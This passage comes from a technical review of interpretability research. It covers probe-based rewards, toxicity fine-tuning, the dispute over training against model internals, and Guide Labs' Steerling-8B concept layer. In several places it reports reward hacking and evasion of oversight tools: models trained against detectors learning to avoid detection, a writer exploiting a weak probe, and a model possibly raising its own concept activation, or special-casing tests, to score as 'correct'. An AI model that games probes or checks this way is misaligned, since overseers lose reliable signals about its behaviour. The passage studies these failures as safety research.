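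Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a summary on the company's website, describes an experiment in which the reward came from a frozen copy of the model, so changing the trained model's representations couldn't raise it. The representations remained stable, but training didn't directly reward changing them. The result therefore doesn't quite support the summary's conclusion that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations".

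A second experiment shows that using a frozen copy doesn't prevent Goodhart's law. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write coding puzzles of suitable difficulty for training another model, the solver. The concept was whether the solver would get a puzzle right one to three times in eight attempts. A probe predicted this from a frozen copy of the puzzle writer with a balanced accuracy of only 65%, where guessing gives 50%.

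Running the solver afterwards gave an independent check on whether the puzzles were suitable. The share that were suitable rose from 10.1% to 20.0%, so optimizing even this weak score helped. Rewarding the writer with the solver's actual results produced only 14.0%, perhaps because a graded score guides training better than a yes or no. But the share of puzzles about sorting, the most common topic, rose from about 32% to 74%, apparently because the writer kept returning to a topic that scored well.

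Training on the lower of two probes' scores reduced the share of puzzles on the most common topic only to 69%, and 17.3% of the puzzles were suitable. In a small test, Wolf and colleagues instead collected puzzles that the probe had wrongly scored as suitable and used them to train another probe. This preserved most of the gain without the same concentration on one topic, which is consistent with the idea that fresh labels on optimized outputs delay overoptimization.

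### Training against toxicity

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) used probes in two ways to train Gemma-3-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model. Each probe was a linear classifier that read the average activations of one layer while the model responded to a toxic comment. A separate text classifier supplied the labels.

In the first method, the original model wrote five responses to each comment, and Wehner and Fritz used a probe to pick the least and most toxic. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then made the least toxic response more likely and the most toxic one less likely. The probe read only the original model's activations, so this is close to training with a frozen copy. For comparison, they also used the text classifier to pick the pairs.

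The second method used the model's own activations. Wehner and Fritz trained the model to predict toxic comments from the internet and added a penalty for activations that a probe classified as toxic:

L = L_text + λ · p(h_θ)

where L_text is the usual loss for predicting text and p is the probe's estimated probability of toxicity. The probe stayed fixed, but its gradients could change the activations.

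The tests after training used the probes from training, probes held out from it, and fresh probes trained on the new model's activations. The original model gave toxic responses to 22% or 23% of the test comments.

| Training | Toxic responses | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier picks pairs | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
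| DPO, one probe picks pairs | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes pick pairs | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Toxic text, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Toxic text, one-probe penalty | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Toxic text, ten-probe penalty | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

When training used the model's own activations, the probe used in the penalty became slightly less accurate, but a fresh probe recovered the concept completely. Wehner and Fritz suspect that training mostly lowered all the scores while preserving their order, so a new threshold would restore much of the old probe's accuracy. This resembles the shift in the coding example.

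This was a mild test of optimization pressure. The penalty reduced toxic responses by only three in a hundred in one training run, which could easily be chance. In a separate comparison of ways to combine ten probes, raising λ from 1 to 1,000 didn't reliably reduce toxicity further. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when training pushes a score a long way.

The DPO results are more surprising, because fresh probes were less accurate after training with the text classifier than after training with probes. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on pairs picked by a probe encourages the model to keep the features the probe detects. But the DPO loss contains only the text of the two responses, whichever method picked them, so the model gets no direct information about the probe. With a single run, the difference may be noise. If it is real, it must come from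 which responses the probe and the classifier picked.

If a newly trained probe can detect the concept, the network still contains information about it. But the original output may no longer be truthful, and people and programs may still be using the old probe and threshold. The new probe's success also doesn't explain why the toxic responses became rarer. Wehner and Fritz couldn't tell whether DPO had removed toxic reasoning or had left it in place while making the responses polite.

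### The dispute over training on internals

Some researchers want developers to keep probes and similar tools out of training. Wehner and Fritz note that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz has called training against them "The Most Forbidden Technique". The main argument is that a probe is most useful as an independent check. If a probe that played no part in training detects no deception, this is evidence that the model isn't deceptive. The same result is weaker evidence if training rewarded the model for it, because the probe may have stopped working. Wehner and Fritz also cite research in which models trained against detectors learned to avoid detection without improving their behavior.

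In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, argues against ruling out all training through probes before researchers have studied which ways of doing it are safe. He accepts that naively sending gradients through a probe makes it ineffective. But training needs some measure of qualities such as factual accuracy, and the model's internals may contain better information about them than its text does. The frozen copy is his main example of a modification that has worked so far.

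McGrath also considers the loss of an independent check a real problem. He proposes using one set of tools for training and a different set for testing. Training needs tools that use few resources, such as probes, while a developer could run much more resource-intensive investigations once before releasing a model. The two sets might still fail together, because many tools rely on the same assumptions about how networks represent information. He says all such solutions are hypothetical and need extensive testing before they are used on the most capable models.

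Probes can lose accuracy even when they are kept out of training. In Wehner and Fritz's experiment, held-out probes were least accurate after training with a text classifier, which never used the model's activations. If the result holds up, developers would have to revalidate their probes after any substantial training, whether or not they use them as rewards.

A held-out probe can also become a target indirectly, through model selection. Suppose the coding company trains ten versions of its agent, tests each with the same held-out probe and releases the one with the best score. If the true values and the probe's errors vary equally between versions, as in the earlier calculation, half of the winner's apparent advantage is error.

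Held-out probes can't reveal errors they share with the training probes. Wehner and Fritz trained their held-out probes on different examples, and the probes learned fairly dissimilar directions, but the same text classifier labeled all the examples. At the coding company, ten probes trained on the same reviewers' marks could all give special-cased changes a high score for "the bug is fixed". The company would learn more by holding out a random sample of the agent's new changes, rerunning the program on each, and comparing the results with the concept output.

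## Concept layers inside large language models

The concept bottleneck models described so far mostly classify images, using at most a few hundred named concepts. A general language model has to continue text on any subject, so it needs a much longer list of concepts and labels for much more data.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and 33,732 named concepts. They trained it with a concept layer from the start, on about 1.35 trillion tokens, and it is the largest such attempt they know of. They work at Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, and all the Steerling results below are the company's own.

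### Where the names and labels come from

Guide Labs derived its concepts from 6.6 million documents, which it split into 44 million short chunks. According to an earlier edition of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the language model Mistral-Small-3.1-24B then wrote free-form tags for each chunk. An algorithm grouped similar tags, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", and Mistral gave each group a name and a short description. After removing incoherent groups and merging near-duplicates, the company had about 33,600 topics. It added a little over 100 labels for tone, references to demographic groups and matters relevant to alignment.

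Guide Labs trained a much smaller network, the annotator, on 2.3 million of these chunks and ran it on 11 billion to label the training text. Each concept label in Steerling's training data is therefore one model's prediction of how another model would tag the chunk. The label records only that the concept occurs somewhere in the chunk.

Mistral also rated how relevant the labels were, on a scale where 2 means "tangentially related" and 3 means "moderately present". Concepts derived directly from the tags averaged 3.50, and the annotator's labels averaged 2.94. Madsen and colleagues count any rating of at least 2 as a success. People who rated a sample of 50 chunks at the earlier stages gave slightly higher ratings than Mistral. Such ratings can reveal labels that don't belong, but not concepts that the annotator missed.

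In a separate study, people rated possible names for 34 concepts after seeing the words that were unusually common in chunks labeled with each concept. Guide Labs' names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people averaged 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 or less. The ratings are good evidence that the names fit the labeled text, but the study didn't use Steerling's activations, so it can't show whether the names fit them.

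Most of these concepts are also easier to label correctly than "the bug is fixed". A competent reader can usually tell whether a passage is about astronomy just by reading it. Even a perfect score on such topics would be little evidence of accuracy on concepts whose labelers can't see the relevant facts.

### From concepts to tokens

Steerling learns by filling in masked tokens. At each position, the network computes a vector h of 4,096 numbers. One head turns h into an activation kᵢ for each named concept, and another produces an activation uⱼ for each of about 101,000 unnamed ones. Every concept also has its own vector, Kᵢ or Uⱼ. The layer adds these vectors up, weighted by their activations:

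h̄ = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε

The residual, ε, is the part of h that the two sums leave out. In the finished model, the sums include only the most active concepts, up to 32 named and 128 unnamed. Each possible token's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h̄, so it splits exactly into a named part, an unnamed part and a residual part.

This exactness holds even if the concepts are wrong. Because the residual is h minus the two sums, h̄ always equals h, as Madsen and colleagues note. Suppose the named part of a token's score is 2, the unnamed part is 5 and the residual part is 1, for a total of 8. If the named activations were replaced with random numbers that contributed −3, the residual part would become 6 and the total would still be 8. The finished model would therefore write the same text with a random concept head.

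During training, the concepts affect the prediction because the developers randomly drop some of the residual. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier version of the layer that had no residual. Guide Labs later compared the two designs in models with about 1.5 billion parameters. Removing the residual lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, from about 36% to 31%, and the company kept the residual.

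### The losses that hold the names in place

The backbone and the concept layer train jointly on four losses:

L = L_text + λ₁ · L_concept + λ₂ · L_reconstruction + λ₃ · L_independence

Guide Labs set all three weights to 1. The text loss is the error in predicting masked tokens. Because the labels describe whole chunks, the concept loss first combines a concept's activations kₜ over the chunk's masked tokens,

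k_chunk = 1 − Π(1 − kₜ)

and then applies cross-entropy to the result. With 75 masked tokens, an activation of only 0.01 at each gives a chunk probability of 0.53, so the activation at one token is not the probability that the passage contains the concept. The formula also treats every unlabeled concept as absent. If the annotator consistently misses a concept in some kind of text, the head learns to miss it there too, as with any consistent label error.

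The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed concepts to supply the difference between h and what the named part would be if the activations matched the labels. When a label is wrong, the unnamed concepts have to compensate, so the correct information can end up in them, where nobody reads it. The same can happen with the side channels in image models.

The independence loss penalizes only linear correlation between the named and unnamed sums. If x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, it has no linear correlation with x², although x determines x² completely. The loss also adjusts only the unnamed head, so it doesn't stop a named activation from taking on extra information.

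To limit such leakage, the developers replaced the predicted named activations with the labels when computing the text loss. They did this every time early in pretraining, half the time later on, and gradually less often during the last 150 billion tokens, until the model relied entirely on its own predictions. In a smaller model, ending the replacement during pretraining left language ability unchanged but lowered alignment, Mistral's rating from 1 to 5 of how well the tokens a concept promotes fit its name. Alignment leveled off near 2.6, compared with about 3.7 when the developers kept using the labels half the time.

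This suggests that the text loss can weaken the connection between a concept's name and its effect on the output, but it doesn't show whether the activations became less accurate. None of the seven design comparisons by Madsen and colleagues varied the weight of the concept loss, so they provide no evidence on how much weight is needed to keep the outputs accurate.

### What Guide Labs measured

Guide Labs made all the measurements in this table. "Fine-tuning" here means training on example conversations after the main training.

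| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | agreement with the annotator's labels |
| Share of token scores from all concepts, named and unnamed | 87.6% | 89.3% | use in prediction |
| Alignment, out of 5 | 3.77 | 3.81 | fit between a name and the tokens its concept promotes |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.55 | 2.86 | linear overlap of named and unnamed parts |

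The concept loss of 0.002 is an average over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any given chunk. In a held-out test, the annotator assigned about 8.3 concepts per chunk. A head that gave every concept a probability of 8.3/33,732, regardless of the text, would have a loss of about 0.0023, which also rounds to 0.002. If Steerling's labels are similarly dense, the loss alone can't show that the head detects anything.

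Ismail and colleagues had earlier used AUROC, which is more informative for rare concepts. They found that detection stayed flat across three model sizes, while Madsen and colleagues report that concept loss improves as models get larger. Both measures used the company's own annotations as ground truth.

The share of token scores combines named and unnamed concepts, and Madsen and colleagues give no separate figure for the named ones. A model could reach 87.6% with 5% from named concepts and 82.6% from unnamed ones. The measure also adds up absolute values. If the named part of a score is 10, the unnamed part −10 and the residual part 1, the measure attributes 95% of the score to concepts, even though the named and unnamed parts cancel out and the net score equals the residual.

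To test steering, Guide Labs added a concept's vector to the network's internal activations while it generated text, and Mistral rated the text from 0 to 2 for the concept's presence and for fluency. Across 72 randomly chosen concepts, the average concept score was 0.03 without steering, 0.91 when the prompt described the concept, and 1.07 with steering. But the steered text was less fluent, scoring 0.97 compared with 1.59 for prompting. After further training that included steering, the steered scores rose to 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for fluency.

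These results are reasonable evidence that the vectors influence the text as their names suggest. They don't show whether the concept head correctly identifies the concepts in a passage. Mistral wrote the original tags, named the concepts and rated their alignment, so an error in how it interprets a concept could affect both the labels and the scores.

On seven standard benchmarks, Steerling averaged 51.6% before fine-tuning. Six models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the concept layer and concluded that the layer reduces performance by a small, roughly fixed amount as models grow. The largest of those runs used less than half a percent of Steerling's computation, and they report no otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without the layer. Benchmark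 scores measure how useful the whole model is, and they would be the same with a random concept head.

### Academic designs

Academic groups have built similar layers at a smaller scale. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), each unit of the layer learns one concept, and a linear layer computes the output from these units. The design works for both text classification and text generation. As in Steerling, a person can read each concept's contribution and change it.

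*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a design that also has an unnamed pathway but uses adversarial training to separate it from the concepts. Typically, a second network tries to recover the concepts from the unnamed pathway, and the model learns to prevent this. This training can remove nonlinear overlap that Guide Labs' penalty would miss. But it removes concept information only from the unnamed pathway, so it wouldn't stop the named outputs from carrying information beyond the concepts they name.

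*Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) applies the idea to proteins, with amino acids in place of words. It argues that using pretrained models instead of labeled concept data makes concept predictions less reliable, a criticism that would also apply to Steerling. Proteins would be good for testing truthfulness because anyone can calculate some of their properties, such as molecular weight, from the sequence.

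### The missing checks

Madsen and colleagues report no comparison of Steerling's concept outputs with independently known facts and no test on passages that the annotator mislabels. They also report no results after reinforcement learning, because their training stops at supervised fine-tuning.

The earlier edition of their paper says a concept's description must accurately describe what the corresponding variable encodes, a standard that would require such checks. It gives the example of a "sports" variable that also carries information about gender. But its evidence from people comes from the study of concept names, which compared the names with labeled text. A "sports" output that leaked gender could do just as well in that study as one that didn't.

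Madsen and colleagues suggest using reinforcement learning to reward models for the concepts they use, much as other researchers have used probes as rewards. Steerling's training on steering could make this riskier, because it trained the head to give a concept a high activation when someone adds that concept's vector to the network's internal activations. A model rewarded for that activation might learn to add the vector itself, without changing what it writes.

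### A feasible test

Researchers could run the missing checks on small models, using short programs that can be tested completely. Each document would contain a task, five example inputs with their correct results, and a program that takes a whole number from 0 to 99. The document would end with the program's result on another input, so predicting the text would require working out what the program does. Running the program on all 100 inputs would show whether it is correct. A labeler that checked only the five examples would also mark programs "correct" if they special-cased those examples.

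Suppose 60% of the programs are correct, 30% fail the examples and 10% are special-cased. The researchers would train models on three versions of the labels:

- the labeler's marks, including its consistent mistakes
- the true answers, with 10% flipped at random
- the labeler's marks, but with no label for the special-cased programs

Researchers could train networks with about 85, 200, 400 and 800 million parameters, using concept weights of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 and three training runs per combination, for a total of 144 runs. At 10 billion tokens per run, this would take roughly 4% of the computation that Guide Labs used for Steerling.

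Let s be the share of special-cased programs that the head calls "correct", and suppose it is right about all the others. Then

accuracy against the labeler's marks = 0.9 + 0.1s
accuracy against the facts = 1 − 0.1s

Any increase in s therefore raises the first accuracy and lowers the second. The researchers should report s separately, because even a change from 0 to 1 moves each accuracy by only 10 percentage points. They should also train a probe on a few hundred correctly labeled programs, including special-cased ones. If the probe can't distinguish special-cased programs from correct ones, a wrong concept output may occur because the model can't tell them apart either, not because it is imitating the labeler.

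With the labeler's marks, s should approach 1 as the head fits its labels better. The outcome is much harder to predict when special-cased programs have no labels, because a truthful head and one that imitates the labeler fit the labels equally well. If s fell as the networks grew, that would support the view that truthful outputs become easier to learn with scale. Comparing results across the four concept weights would show whether a stronger concept loss changes this trend.

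Next, the researchers would have some of the trained models write programs for new tasks and reward those models for a high "correct" activation. In some runs, a frozen copy of the model would supply the activation, and in others the model in training would supply its own. The researchers would reward a control group for programs that work on all 100 inputs. At several points during training, they would run every new program and record the activation, the labeler's mark and the true answer.

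They would also rescore a fixed set of old programs each time. If the activations for these programs rose, training would have changed the network's representation. If those activations stayed the same while the model wrote more special-cased programs that scored highly, the model would be exploiting mistakes the head had already learned.
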